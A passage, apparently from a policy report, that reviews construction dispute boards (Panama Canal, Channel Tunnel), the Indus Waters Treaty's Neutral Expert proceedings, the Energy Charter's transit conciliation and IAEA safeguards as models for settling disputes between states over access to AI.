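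The builders then asked American courts to throw out the award because the arbitrators had not disclosed lucrative appointments and other ties among themselves. The Eleventh Circuit refused on 18 August 2023 (the authority's lawyers say the 17th), holding that the builders had presented nothing close to what the law requires. The US Supreme Court let the ruling stand. The courts considered only whether the arbitration had been fair enough to stand, and nobody with authority over the contract will now review whether the board or the arbitrators were right about the basalt.

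### The Panama Canal: when the board gave too little

The builders did better on labour costs. KHL's *Contractors win additional $34.9 million in Panama Canal expansion dispute* reports that in May 2023 another tribunal awarded them $34.9 million on top of what the board had given them. The same tribunal rejected a far larger claim for redesigning the lock gates to withstand earthquakes.

Both sides claimed a win. Sacyr's *GUPC to receive $35 million more from ACP (Autoridad Canal de Panamá)* put the labour money in its title and noted that the decision on it was unanimous, while the decision on the gates was not. In the authority's account, carried in Crew Mirror's *$671 Million Claim Dismissed by International Chamber of Commerce*, the builders might receive the extra money, but only if they were entitled to more time, which the authority still disputed.

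By October 2025 the builders had made more than 20 referrals to the board, by Panama's count, and had started eight arbitrations, which were merged into five.

| Dispute | Final award | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary dam on the Pacific side | July 2017 | Builders denied $194 million and 247 extra days |
| Advance payments | December 2018 | Builders must repay $847 million plus $13 million in interest |
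| Basalt and concrete | February 2021, after the main ruling of September 2020 | Builders return about $240 million |
| Lock gates and labour | May 2023 | Gates claim rejected, $34.9 million added for labour |
| Delay and disruption | Pending in October 2025 | Builders were claiming $2.97 billion in 2020 |

Only two of the results can be compared with the board's own figures, and they point in opposite directions. The arbitrators took back nearly everything the board had awarded for the basalt, but thought it had been too cautious on labour. A survey that counts "overturned" decisions might record the labour decision as a reversal, a confirmation or neither, and an owner and a contractor would interpret each label very differently.

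The rule of paying first largely worked as intended. The builders could use the disputed money while they finished the locks, and the authority got its locks and an order for repayment. The authority could also pursue Sacyr, Impregilo and their Belgian partner Jan De Nul for the money, because they were parties to the arbitration alongside GUPC. But correcting the board's decision took almost six years, and the builders contested the correction in court for more than three years after that.

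The authority's compliance matters because the ICSID tribunal treated it as an organ of the Panamanian state. It paid a contested sum of more than $200 million on the vote of two people, though it badly needed the locks and was paying the people who could finish them. Sacyr alleged that the authority had also obstructed the board and refused to comply with its decisions on liability. The ICSID tribunal dismissed all of Sacyr's claims in October 2025, mainly because they were contractual complaints that did not belong under an investment treaty, so the allegation was neither proved nor refuted. It does point to a weakness in decisions that find one side liable without setting a sum, since the loser can say that it accepts the finding and then argue indefinitely about what follows from it.

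Even the facts about the rock are not fully settled. When the ICSID hearing opened in June 2024, Sacyr produced a purchase order for a 2005 test of the basalt's durability, which it said whistleblowers had brought to its attention. The tribunal admitted the document but found no adequate proof that Panama had deliberately hidden information. The test remains an issue in the last arbitration. A board that must rule in 84 days will often decide without evidence of this kind, but apparently a tribunal that takes five years may also have to.

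### The Channel Tunnel's cooling system

The Channel Tunnel's builders also threatened to stop work, and the owner asked a court to prevent them. Eurotunnel, a pair of British and French companies with a concession from both governments, hired a consortium of ten construction firms in 1986. The original contract did not include a cooling system. Eurotunnel ordered one when it became clear that trains would heat the tunnel too much without it, but the two sides could not agree on the price. In October 1991 the builders wrote that they would suspend work on the cooling system unless Eurotunnel paid what they were asking.

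Clause 67 of the contract already allowed either side to take a dispute to a panel of three independent experts, who had 90 days to decide. The builders had to keep working in every case. If the panel's decision was unanimous, both sides had to obey it at once, unless and until arbitrators in Brussels revised it. Under that rule, the Panama board's two-to-one decision on the basalt would not have been binding.

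Eurotunnel did not want to wait for the panel, so it asked the High Court in London for an injunction to stop the builders from suspending work. The judge was willing to grant one but did not need to, because the builders promised to continue. The Court of Appeal then held that English courts had no power to make such an order when the parties had agreed to arbitrate abroad.

In January 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against Eurotunnel on different grounds. In *Channel Tunnel Group Ltd v Balfour Beatty Construction Ltd*, Lord Mustill concluded that English courts had the power to grant an injunction in support of a foreign arbitration, but he declined to use it. His reasons are relevant to any agreement that provides for a panel.

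Eurotunnel was asking the court for almost the same order it would seek from the panel and the arbitrators. If judges ordered the builders to keep working until the case ended, the cooling system would be finished by then, leaving very little to decide. An order that only froze the position would leave the main question open. Lord Mustill also thought that if any court should step in, the courts of Belgium, where the arbitration would take place, were the more natural choice.

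He put most weight on what the parties had agreed. They were large companies with long experience of construction disputes. They had deliberately kept their disputes out of the English and French courts, and they must have known that a panel followed by arbitration had weaknesses. He thought it "quite beside the point" that Eurotunnel now found the method "too slow to suit their purpose".

This was hard on Eurotunnel, which was relying on a clause that required the builders to keep working whatever happened. That clause was less useful if no one could enforce it quickly. But a court that stepped in whenever the panel was slow would soon be deciding the disputes itself, and a French company might not have signed a contract that gave English judges that role. Ninety days is a reasonable time to price a cooling system, but far too long to wait for a decision on whether the builders may stop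 work. In 1986, the parties could instead have given the panel, or one of its members, the power to issue an order within a few days requiring work to continue, which would have been a better remedy.

The case concerned private companies, and Eurotunnel at least had access to a court that could have granted the order, although it declined to. A state that lost its access to AI would seldom have such a court, so the agreement itself would have to provide for any urgent relief.

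### One contract against 231

By Glover's figures, the 231 projects in Smith and Grutters' survey were worth a total of $2.85 billion, less than the Panama locks contract alone. The average project cost about $12 million, and a board on a job of that size might rule on a few hundred metres of drainage or a late delivery of steel. Most losing parties in such disputes will pay, because arbitration could easily cost more than the claim.

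An average that counts every decision equally therefore mostly reflects small disputes. The basalt decision would have been one of 512 in the survey, but its reversal could involve more money than hundreds of accepted decisions combined. Losers also have more reason to fight when the stakes are higher, so the compliance rate for the largest disputes is likely to be below 66%, though nobody has published figures showing how far below.

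Both of the big projects, in Panama and under the Channel, also had a crisis that a compliance rate would not capture. Before any panel had ruled, the builders used their control of the work to press for cash. In Panama, negotiation and a financing deal ended the stoppage. Under the Channel, the builders' own promise kept the work going at the critical moment. A survey would record a board that played no part in either crisis as having no reversals.

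In an AI dispute, the provider would be in the builders' position, because it could stop the service first and argue afterwards. But the builders were companies that wanted to be paid for finishing, while a government that cuts off access for security reasons may not want anything the other side can offer. If anything, this makes the government harder to persuade. The high compliance rates come mostly from disputes in which the loser had to pay a modest sum to a partner whose work it still needed. In an AI cutoff between states, complying might require more than a modest payment, and the loser might not need anything from the other side.

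## The Neutral Expert under the Indus Waters Treaty

The Indus Waters Treaty is the fullest test of binding expert determination between states. India and Pakistan signed it in 1960, with the World Bank as a third signatory. Under the treaty, an engineer called the Neutral Expert settles listed technical differences. One Neutral Expert has decided a case, and both governments accepted the result. A second case began in 2016 and had produced no final decision by late August 2026, although India had already started building the disputed dam.

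The treaty gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin and Pakistan the three western ones, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab. India lies upstream on the western rivers and may build hydroelectric plants there, but the treaty limits their design so that India cannot hold back much water. Millions of Pakistanis depend on these rivers for drinking water and farming, according to the German broadcaster DW. The two countries disagree about how the plants should be designed, and engineers can test much of what they dispute. Pakistan fears that a dam with too much storage, or with large gates low in the wall, would let India withhold water when crops need it or release it as a flood. India argues that its gates must pass heavy floods and the silt that Himalayan rivers carry.

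### The commission, the expert and the court

A disagreement goes first to the Permanent Indus Commission, which has one commissioner from each country. If the commissioners cannot resolve it, either one can have it sent to a Neutral Expert if they think it is covered by the list in the treaty's Annexure F. Other disagreements become "disputes", which the governments must try to settle by negotiation before either can demand a Court of Arbitration, normally a panel of seven lawyers and engineers.

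The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an organisation in The Hague, provides administrative support for both the expert and the Court of Arbitration but decides nothing itself. Its name is easily confused with the Court's, and newspapers often credit the organisation with the Court's rulings.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on Certain Issues Pertaining to the Competence of the Neutral Expert* (2025) reproduces the 23 questions that Annexure F lists for the Neutral Expert. They include where a river's drainage basin ends, how much water a canal loses along the way, and whether a new plant meets the treaty's design rules. The last question is partly legal, because one rule requires the turbine intakes to be at the highest level "consistent with satisfactory and economical construction and operation", and applying it requires interpreting that phrase.

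The expert must be "a highly qualified engineer". The expert sets the procedure but has to give each side an adequate hearing, and cannot deal with financial compensation unless both governments ask. If the commissioners disagree about whether a question is on the list, the expert decides that too, whereas English courts make that decision themselves.

The expert's decision on a listed question is final and binds both governments and any later Court of Arbitration. The treaty provides no appeal and no exception for manifest error. India and Pakistan therefore agreed to be bound more tightly by an engineer's decision than an owner is by a FIDIC dispute board's.

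### Baglihar, the case that ended

The first case before a Neutral Expert concerned Baglihar, an Indian hydroelectric plant on the Chenab. Pakistan asked the World Bank for an expert in January 2005, and in May the Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss dam engineer. He gave his decision 21 months later, on 12 February 2007.

Pakistan objected mainly to the gates in the dam's spillway, the structure that lets floodwater past. Lafitte accepted the gates because of the site's large floods and heavy silt. But he told India to reduce the dam's freeboard, its height above the highest planned water level, from 4.5 metres to 3. India also had to cut the plant's storage by about 5 million cubic metres and raise the turbine intakes by about 3 metres. Both governments claimed victory, and India opened the plant in 2008.

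Baglihar is good evidence that two hostile states can accept an engineer's final decision. It is weaker evidence that they would comply with an unfavourable one, because the required changes were modest and each side got something it wanted. India kept building during the case, and nobody knows whether it would have removed a finished spillway if Lafitte had rejected the gates.

The case also led the two governments to prefer different ways of settling the next dispute. In 2013, a Court of Arbitration hearing a dispute about Kishenganga, another Indian plant, held that an expert's decision applies only to the plant concerned. It also barred India, except in emergencies, from emptying later reservoirs to flush out silt, which Lafitte had been willing to allow at Baglihar. Because India was planning many more plants, Pakistan now had reason to prefer a court that could set general rules, while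 India had reason to prefer an engineer who would assess each dam separately.

### Six years to appoint an expert

The current case again concerns Kishenganga, along with Ratle, an 850-megawatt plant on the Chenab. Pakistan asked for a Court of Arbitration on 19 August 2016. On 6 September, India's commissioner asked the two governments to agree on a Neutral Expert. They did not agree within the month the treaty allows, so on 4 October India asked the World Bank to appoint one. India was therefore the claimant, asking an expert to confirm that its own dams complied with the treaty.

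The World Bank now had two requests about the same plants. It warned both governments that pursuing the two procedures together "could seriously imperil the Treaty". On 5 December 2016 it suggested several experts, including the engineer Michel Lino. Pakistan replied four days later that it did not object to Lino, although it still denied that an expert should hear the case. On 12 December the Bank's president paused both procedures.

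The pause lasted almost six years. On 13 October 2022, the Bank appointed Lino as Neutral Expert and Sean Murphy, an American law professor, as chairman of the Court of Arbitration. By then India had finished building Kishenganga, so a ruling against its design could no longer prevent construction.

India called the pause "well-considered", while Pakistan said that the Bank had broken the treaty. The Bank reasonably worried about contradictory rulings, but Pakistan has the better argument, since the treaty requires the Bank to appoint an expert when the governments fail to and does not mention pausing. Its drafters gave the two governments a month to choose an expert but set no deadline for the Bank, evidently because they expected only the governments to stall.

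An agreement on AI access would need a deadline for the outside appointer too, and a second appointer in case the first does not act in time, because most AI models stay in use for less than the six years this appointment took.

### An expert and a court at the same time

India accepted Lino's appointment but not the Court's. It argued that the Court could not lawfully be set up once Lino had the case, because Article IX(6) of the treaty suspends the procedure for setting up a court while a Neutral Expert is handling the same difference. India told the World Bank on 21 December 2022 that it "expressly decline[d] to accept or recognize the existence" of the Court, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2023). India has never appeared before the Court. It also refused to name its two arbitrators, according to the Indian news site ThePrint, so the Court sits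 with five members instead of seven.

The Court ruled on these objections in July 2023. Deccan Herald's *Court rejects India's objections over water treaty arbitration* reports that the Court found Pakistan had started the case properly and that India's absence did not remove the Court's power to decide it. The treaty lets the Court and the expert each rule on their own competence.

The dates support the Court's position. When Pakistan requested arbitration in August 2016, no neutral expert was considering the dispute, and India had not yet asked for one. If a later request could stop an arbitration, either government could avoid the Court by requesting an expert as soon as the other filed its case.

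India still has a point about duplication, which Article IX(6) seems designed to prevent. In August 2025 the Court interpreted the treaty's rules on gates, intakes, freeboard and pondage, which is the water a plant may store for short periods to match demand for electricity. Lino has to apply the same rules to Ratle and Kishenganga. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) describes a further ruling of 15 May 2026 on how to calculate the pondage a plant is allowed. Lino still had to decide whether Ratle's 23.86 million cubic metres was too much.

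So far the two bodies have avoided open conflict. The Court has ruled on what the treaty means in general, while Lino examines the two plants and has invited both governments to comment on the Court's awards. But the treaty would have caused less trouble if it had stated which body goes first when each side chooses a different one.

Pakistan also challenged Lino's power to hear the case, arguing that the differences were part of a wider legal disagreement that belonged before the Court. On 7 January 2025, Lino decided that he could hear all the points India had referred to him. By then he had been in office for almost 27 months, longer than Lafitte took to decide the whole Baglihar case.

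### Lino's letter of 11 April 2025

India was building at Ratle while Lino considered his powers. It had diverted the Chenab around the dam site in January 2024, according to Power Line's *Chenab river successfully diverted at Ratle HEP in J&K* (2024). In December 2024 Pakistan asked Lino to keep construction from overtaking the proceedings. It later proposed that he ask India to promise formally not to pour concrete for the lower spillway until at least 30 days after his second site visit.

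Pakistan argued that an expert has an inherent power to keep the proceedings effective. It also relied on two paragraphs of Annexure F, one letting the expert set the procedure and the other requiring governments to give the expert the facilities needed for the work. India replied that the request was in effect for an interim measure, which the treaty gives an expert no power to order.

Lino agreed with India on the main point. In his reply of 11 April 2025, quoted in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026), he wrote that a promise to stop pouring concrete "goes beyond the conduct of these proceedings and affects the construction". Neither paragraph therefore allowed him to require it. He did order India to supply, by 25 April, a schedule for buying the dam's gates, and asked it to keep him informed of changes.

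He was probably right, because the treaty expressly lets a Court of Arbitration order interim measures but gives experts no similar power. An expert who claimed the power anyway would have given India an obvious reason to reject his final decision. But the result made little practical sense, because the expert could not stop India from finishing the spillway before he ruled on it.

India had scheduled the spillway and intake work from late 2025 to the second half of 2027, and Lino expected to decide in 2027. He could only warn India that it might have to modify parts of the dam it had already built, including excavations, concrete and machinery. He also recalled India's assurance that it understood his final decision would be binding.

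The warning has some legal value, since India cannot later say that it did not expect the cost of rebuilding. The 2011 Kishenganga tribunal also recognised that a state may build at its own risk while a case is pending, according to a UN summary, *Award in the Arbitration regarding the Indus Waters Kishenganga* (2013). But a risk deters a government only if it expects to bear the consequences. Once the spillway is finished, Pakistan would have to persuade India to cut into a working dam, and India could offer to discuss compensation instead.

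### India leaves its own case

On 22 April 2025, eleven days after Lino's letter, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of supporting the attack, which Pakistan denied. India then announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan gave up its support for cross-border terrorism.

India asked Lino to put the case on hold. Pakistan objected that a claimant cannot withdraw a case without the other side's consent. On 17 June Lino refused India's request, reasoning that a suspension would last until India changed its mind and would therefore let one side decide when the proceedings stopped and started. He did not judge the abeyance itself, because both governments had told him that he had no power to do so. Ten days later the Court of Arbitration reached a similar conclusion about its own case, and added that abeyance did not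 remove the expert's competence either.

India then announced that it would take no further part. It did not send the schedule Lino had ordered, file further arguments or attend the next meeting.

India left because of a security crisis unrelated to dam design. Its complaint about parallel proceedings cannot explain the decision, because India had asked for the expert, and Lino had upheld its choice of procedure in January and refused in April to seek a pause in its construction. A government could likewise leave an AI agreement after a terrorist attack or a border clash, even if it was satisfied with the panel, the procedure and the rulings so far.

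### Deciding without India

Lino had gathered much of the evidence he needed before India stopped taking part. He had India's written case and many of its documents, and in June 2024 he had spent nine days visiting Kishenganga and Ratle with both delegations. If India had stopped taking part in 2023, he would have had to judge the two plants mainly from documents and from what Pakistan told him.

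Lino has repeatedly said that India can return at any time, and that he would then consult both governments about changing the timetable. Only Pakistan attended the fourth meeting, in Vienna from 17 to 21 November 2025. Lino questioned Pakistan about India's case as well as its own, then sent India the transcript and invited its comments, but India did not reply.

At that meeting Pakistan asked Lino to split the case, ruling first on Ratle's gates, intakes and freeboard, by mid-June 2026, and leaving pondage and everything else until the end of January 2027. Pakistan feared that India was approaching "a point of no return". Under India's last schedule, crews would start concreting up to the crest of the lower spillway on 14 December 2025 and finish on 31 January 2027. Pakistan's commissioner said that undoing the work afterwards would be "difficult, expensive and potentially impossible".

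Lino refused on 18 December 2025, in a letter sent by the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2025). He explained that the parts of a dam depend on each other, and that the amount of water a plant stores, called pondage, affects where its intakes and outlets should go. If he ruled early using an assumed water level, he might find when he reached pondage that he had missed something. He thought the "potential gain of a few months" was not worth that risk. He also found that the press reports Pakistan had sent him about faster construction were vague and also described delays.

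Lino's engineering argument is hard to fault, but he underestimated the gain from an early ruling. Pakistan's proposal would have produced a ruling on the gates about seven months before the final decision was then scheduled. His timetable has since slipped, and he now expects to finish in July 2027, about 13 months after Pakistan's proposed date. Specialists tend to value a complete answer more than an early one. Governments that want an early answer from a panel should write the deadline into the agreement and accept that the answer may be rougher.

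India's absence also left Lino without a response to Pakistan's engineers, so he decided to run more tests of his own. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Terms of Reference for Modelling Specialists* (2026), dated 25 May, appoints four engineers to build computer models under his direction. One model follows silt down the Chenab into the future Ratle reservoir, and another shows how water would move near the dam's intakes and spillway. The third estimates how much silt settled in the Kishenganga reservoir between 2019 and 2023, which gives Lino real measurements from a finished plant.

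Pakistan agreed to work out a fuller alternative design for Ratle for the engineers to model. It had not done so earlier because it did not want Lino simply to choose between two designs. The four engineers follow Lino's instructions and may not judge whether a design complies with the treaty. Both governments receive the instructions, models and data, and can question the engineers at a meeting.

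This is a sensible way to deal with an absent party, because the expert can test the other side's claims instead of just accepting them. However, it takes time and could give India another reason to reject the result. All four engineers work for ISL, a French firm whose chief technical officer, Luc Deroo, is Lino's assistant in the case. Pakistan accepted their independence. India did not comment, despite having several chances to object in time, but it might still raise the connection later.

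Lino had still not made a final decision in late August 2026, when the Permanent Court of Arbitration's case page, *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)*, listed the case as pending.

### The freeze of August 2026

Lino could not order a pause, so in March 2026 Pakistan asked the Court of Arbitration, which had that power, to limit construction at Ratle. The Court held a three-day hearing in April, and India "did not respond to an invitation to participate", according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026).

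There was a precedent for this request. In an earlier case, in which India took part, Pakistan asked a Court of Arbitration on 6 June 2011 to stop work at Kishenganga. The Court temporarily halted work on parts of the dam 109 days later, on 23 September. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the order covered permanent works that might prevent the river from returning to its natural channel. An interim measure was "necessary" under the treaty if it would preserve the Court's ability to give an effective award. According to the UN summary, the Court did not require the urgency and irreparable harm that the International Court of Justice looks for.

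In the first of two rulings on 31 August 2026, the new Court held that India's decision to hold the treaty in abeyance had no legal effect and that the treaty remained in force. According to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026), the Court found that neither the treaty nor general international law lets a state suspend its obligations by invoking sovereignty. The Court added that even if India's accusation of terrorism were true, such conduct would not be a serious breach of a treaty that deals only with water.

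The Court also unanimously granted, with changes, three of the five interim measures Pakistan wanted. India must not concrete the dam wall above a specified level, and a similar limit applies to the structure that feeds water to the turbines. Both limits last until 90 days after Lino's final decision. Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) also gives July 2027 as the expected date of that decision. Until Lino decides, India must tell him, the Court and Pakistan about any changes to its construction schedule.

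ThePrint reports that the Court found Pakistan's objections to the design plausible, without deciding whether they were right. The Court relied on India's schedule, under which much of the concrete would be in place before Lino ruled. Removing reinforced concrete afterwards would be extremely difficult and costly. Lino had set out the same facts 16 months earlier, when he lacked the power to act on them.

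The order also stretches the Court's authority. The treaty allows interim measures while the Court reaches its own award, but this order protects a decision that the Neutral Expert will make. The Court reasoned that its power also covers protecting the proceedings before the expert. This reading fits the treaty's purpose, though India could have made a reasonable argument against it if it had appeared.

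Pakistan got a freeze almost 21 months after it first asked Lino for help, from a court that India does not recognise. Without the parallel arbitration, it would have had nobody else to ask. If two governments want a technical panel to be able to order a freeze, their agreement needs to give the panel itself that power and set a short deadline for using it. Even a court with an express power took more than three months in 2011 and more than five in 2026.

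The dates below show how construction and the case progressed side by side.

| Date | The case | Ratle |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Lino has not yet ruled on his competence | India diverts the Chenab |
| April 2025 | Lino finds he cannot seek a pause | India's schedule has spillway work starting late in the year |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Lino refuses to split the case | A minister opens the concreting works |
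| July 2026 | Lino revises his timetable again | A flood damages the temporary dam |
| 31 August 2026 | The Court limits concreting | India says the order will not affect its projects |
| July 2027 | Lino's final decision is due | |
| November 2028 | | India's estimated completion date |

### Has India stopped?

India rejected the ruling the same day. Its foreign ministry said that the Court's pronouncements "will have no effect on India's actions" on its projects and that the treaty remained in abeyance, according to *India rejects again IWT 'award' by 'illegally constituted' Court of Arbitration* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS.

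The earlier signs suggest India meant this. In January 2026 its power minister visited Ratle, laid the foundation stone for the concrete work and urged the builders to finish on time, according to NBM Media's *Union Power Minister Reviews NHPC Hydro Projects in J&K* (2026). Construction World's *Centre to Fast-Track Four Hydro Projects in Kishtwar* reports that the ministry had been pressing for faster work since India suspended the treaty.

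But saying that an order has no effect doesn't prove that crews have broken it. The limits apply only above certain levels, which the wall may not have reached. India stopped sharing its schedule in 2025, so Pakistan and Lino have no official figures to check, and no public evidence shows whether India has poured concrete above the limits since August. Satellite photographs could show roughly how high the wall has risen. Outsiders could see even less of what an AI provider was doing inside its own data centres.

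The Chenab may have delayed the Ratle dam more than any ruling has. *July 2026* (2026), by SANDRP, a network that monitors dams in South Asia, reports that on 23 July 2026 a flood on the river damaged the temporary dam that keeps water out of the construction site. It also reports that India's power ministry told parliament that month that Ratle and three neighbouring plants were on average about three and a half years late. India originally planned to open Ratle in May 2026. If the delays continue, Lino may reach his decision before the spillway is finished, whether or not India obeys the Court.

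## Treaties that require performance while a dispute is pending

The Indus Waters Treaty doesn't specify whether India must stop building while a case is pending, so Pakistan had to ask a court to halt construction. Some other agreements set rules for this period in advance. The Energy Charter Treaty forbids a country from cutting off fuel that crosses its territory while a dispute is pending, and nuclear safeguards agreements let the International Atomic Energy Agency's board demand urgent action. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal gave its members about a month to discuss a dispute before one of them could stop performing. Of these disputes, the 2003 one between Malaysia and Singapore over land reclamation ended best, although the two countries had only a general rule letting a court order provisional measures.

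### The Energy Charter's rule on transit

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 covers trade and investment in energy, mainly in Europe and the former Soviet Union. Article 7 deals with transit, the movement of oil, gas or electricity through one country on its way to another. The transit country has leverage in any dispute about fees because it can stop the flow.

Under Article 7(6), a transit country may not "interrupt or reduce" the existing flow until the treaty's dispute procedure is over. It also may not let a company it controls do so, or require any other company under its jurisdiction to do so. Stănescu explains in *Article 7 Transit* that this prevents a government from avoiding the obligation by acting through a pipeline company. However, a contract can allow interruptions, which Stănescu considers a problem because the parties could agree to almost any kind of self-help. A separate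 article also lets governments protect their essential security, as long as this is not a disguised restriction on transit.

Under Article 7(7), a government in the dispute refers it to the Secretary General of the Energy Charter, who has 30 days to appoint an experienced conciliator from a country that is not involved. The conciliator then has 90 days to bring the two sides to an agreement. If that fails, the conciliator recommends a solution, which nobody has to accept, and sets "interim tariffs and other terms and conditions". The governments, including any that refused to take part, must observe these interim terms for 12 months or until the dispute is resolved, whichever comes first.

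The Energy Charter Secretariat's *Commentary to the Rules Concerning the Conduct of Conciliation of Transit Disputes* (2016) calls this procedure a hybrid of voluntary conciliation and binding interim decision. The official who chaired the drafting avoided the word "arbitration" because he thought it would confuse people, since the decision was not final.

A party to a FIDIC contract has to comply only once the board has ruled, but Article 7 requires the gas to keep flowing from the first day of the dispute, so the conciliator only has to settle the terms. Those are mostly about money, so a tribunal that later sets a lower tariff can order the transit country to repay the difference with interest.

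The transit country gets some protection too. It collects the interim tariff, and after 12 months it may stop the flow if the dispute is still unresolved. The Secretary General can also refuse to appoint a second conciliator for the same transit. Without this power, the countries at either end of the pipe could avoid settling by filing one complaint after another.

Before one government can impose conciliation on another, the parties must exhaust every relevant procedure they have already agreed to, including those in contracts between their companies. This condition, which the energy industry asked for in 1993, is the weak point because any arbitration required by a contract could take years.

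### The gas cutoff of January 2009

Ukraine bought gas from Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, and carried Gazprom's gas to Europe through pipelines run by its state company, Naftogaz. At the end of 2008 the two sides had not agreed on a price for Ukraine's gas or a tariff for transit. On 1 January 2009 Gazprom stopped supplying Ukraine but kept sending gas for Europe.

*The Russo-Ukrainian Gas Dispute of January 2009* (Stern, Pirani and Yafimava, 2009) reconstructs what happened next. The first quarrel was about fuel for the pipeline's compressors. Naftogaz said that it needed up to 23 million cubic metres of gas a day and that, without a contract, it was entitled to take this from the gas bound for Europe. Gazprom called this theft and claimed that 65.3 million cubic metres had gone missing in four days. Naftogaz's figures showed a gap of 52.2 million over six days. Ukraine's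 position was weak because pipeline companies elsewhere normally provide this fuel themselves and include its cost in the tariff, but the amounts were small compared with the roughly 300 million cubic metres that entered the system on a normal day.

On 5 January, in a televised meeting, Vladimir Putin, then Russia's prime minister, approved a plan to cut deliveries. The next day Gazprom said Ukraine had shut three of the four export lines at 2:30 a.m. Naftogaz denied it, and Ukraine's president said Gazprom had reduced the daily flow from 262 million cubic metres to 73 million. On 7 January the gas stopped completely. Gazprom's chief executive said his company had stopped deliveries because Ukraine had closed the system, while Naftogaz said it had closed the system because Gazprom had stopped deliveries at 7:44 that morning.

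The cutoff lasted 13 days in midwinter. Bulgaria lost all its Russian gas and had two or three days' worth in storage, enough for about a third of its demand.

The EU arranged for monitors from Russia, Ukraine, the European Commission and European gas companies to watch the metering stations where gas entered and left Ukraine. Their arrival was delayed when Russia objected to a handwritten note that Ukraine's prime minister, Yulia Tymoshenko, had added to her signature on the monitoring terms. The note referred to a declaration that blamed Russia, and everyone had to sign again. No gas was flowing when the monitors took up their posts on 11 and 12 January.

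A meter reading of zero could not show who was to blame, because Gazprom and Naftogaz had to agree each day on how much gas one would send and the other would take, and the flow would stop if either refused. Naftogaz had also reversed the flow in its pipelines to bring stored gas from western Ukraine to cities in the east. When Gazprom offered on 12 January to restart a single route, Naftogaz declined and asked for all the routes to reopen together. Monitors posted before the contracts ran out could have recorded which change came first, but somebody would still have had to decide whether taking fuel gas justified a cut in deliveries.

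Money and politics ended the cutoff. Naftogaz wanted 140 million cubic metres of gas to refill the pipes, and neither side would pay for it. A group of energy companies, including Gazprom, drew up an agreement in 36 hours to finance the gas. The companies never had to pay, but Stern and colleagues think the offer probably hastened a settlement by removing Ukraine's last objection. Russia and Ukraine signed new ten-year contracts on 19 January, and gas reached Europe again the next day.

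### Why nobody used the conciliator

The Energy Charter Secretariat's *Statements of the Secretary General on the Russia-Ukraine gas dispute* (2009) show that on 9 January the Secretary General, André Mernier, invited the parties to use Article 7(7) and named George Verberg, a former head of the Dutch gas company Gasunie, as an available conciliator. He repeated the offer on 14 January, but neither government accepted it.

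Only a government that is party to a dispute can start the procedure, and both Ukraine and Russia had reasons not to. Ukraine could have asked for an interim tariff, but it would have had to let Russia's gas through in the meantime, giving up its main source of pressure. Russia had signed the treaty but not ratified it, so Stern and colleagues conclude that it could not start conciliation. Others argue that it could, because it was applying the treaty provisionally. In 2015 the member governments changed the rules to let countries in that position use the procedure, but Russia had already stopped applying the treaty provisionally.

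The countries that suffered most were badly placed to act because their gas companies had contracts with Gazprom and none with Ukraine. Their governments could arguably have started arbitration under a different article of the treaty, but none did, and none publicly accused Ukraine of breaking the treaty. Unclear wording may also have discouraged them. According to the Energy Charter Secretariat, several government delegations had complained in the early 2000s that ambiguities in the treaty, including the condition about exhausting other procedures, were inhibiting use of the conciliator.

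Conciliation would also have been slow. If a government had referred the dispute on 7 January and everyone had used all the time allowed, the conciliator would have set interim terms on 7 May. Ukraine already had a duty to keep the gas moving, so in principle the delay would not have mattered, but there was no quick way to make anyone restart the flow once it had stopped.

Stern and colleagues argue that Ukraine's own statements proved a breach, since it admitted taking fuel gas and refused to restart transit without a new agreement. They also doubt that Ukraine would have obeyed a conciliator. *Russian Gas, Ukrainian Pipelines, and European Supply Security* (2009) blames both countries for violating their agreements. That seems a fairer verdict on the whole crisis, but Article 7(6) applies only to the transit country. It does not forbid a supplier to stop sending gas, and it could not settle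 the underlying dispute over the price Ukraine paid for its own supply. A state that provides AI to another would usually be in Gazprom's position, so a promise copied from Article 7(6) would not bind it.

As of June 2016, no government had ever used the conciliation procedure. The EU itself left the treaty in 2025.

### Urgent demands from nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its agreements with countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons follow the agency's 1972 model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, usually known as INFCIRC/153.

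Paragraph 18 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's model safeguards agreement is a strong form of the rule that states must comply while a dispute is pending. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, can decide that an action by a country is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nuclear material has not been diverted to weapons. It can then call on the country to act without delay, even if a dispute procedure has begun. Under paragraph 19, if the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that nothing has been diverted, it can report the country to the UN Security Council and cut off technical help.

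Under paragraphs 20 to 22, the two sides must consult about a disagreement if either asks, and a country can ask the Board to discuss its complaint. If that fails, either side can take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. Each side picks one arbitrator, and those two pick the chair. If any of these choices takes more than 30 days, the President of the International Court of Justice can make the appointment.

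According to Fisher and Mayhew's *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements* (2023), however, the governments that negotiated the model debated whether arbitration should cover suspected diversion and decided against it. A country therefore cannot ask arbitrators to overturn a finding under paragraph 19 or the measures that follow from it. Fisher and Mayhew suggest that long-running obstruction of inspectors could still go to arbitration if it does not amount to a case of possible diversion.

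The exclusion does not mention paragraph 18, so going by the wording, a country could open a building to inspectors after an urgent demand and later ask arbitrators whether the Board was entitled to make that demand. A ruling in the country's favour might limit future demands, but the inspectors would already have seen inside the building.

Nobody has started such an arbitration, and Directors General have preferred private diplomacy. Fisher and Mayhew point out that arbitration would be risky for both sides. If the agency brought a case and lost, its credibility could suffer. If a country brought one and lost, it might look petulant, and if it won, others might be tempted to bring unjustified cases that waste time and money.

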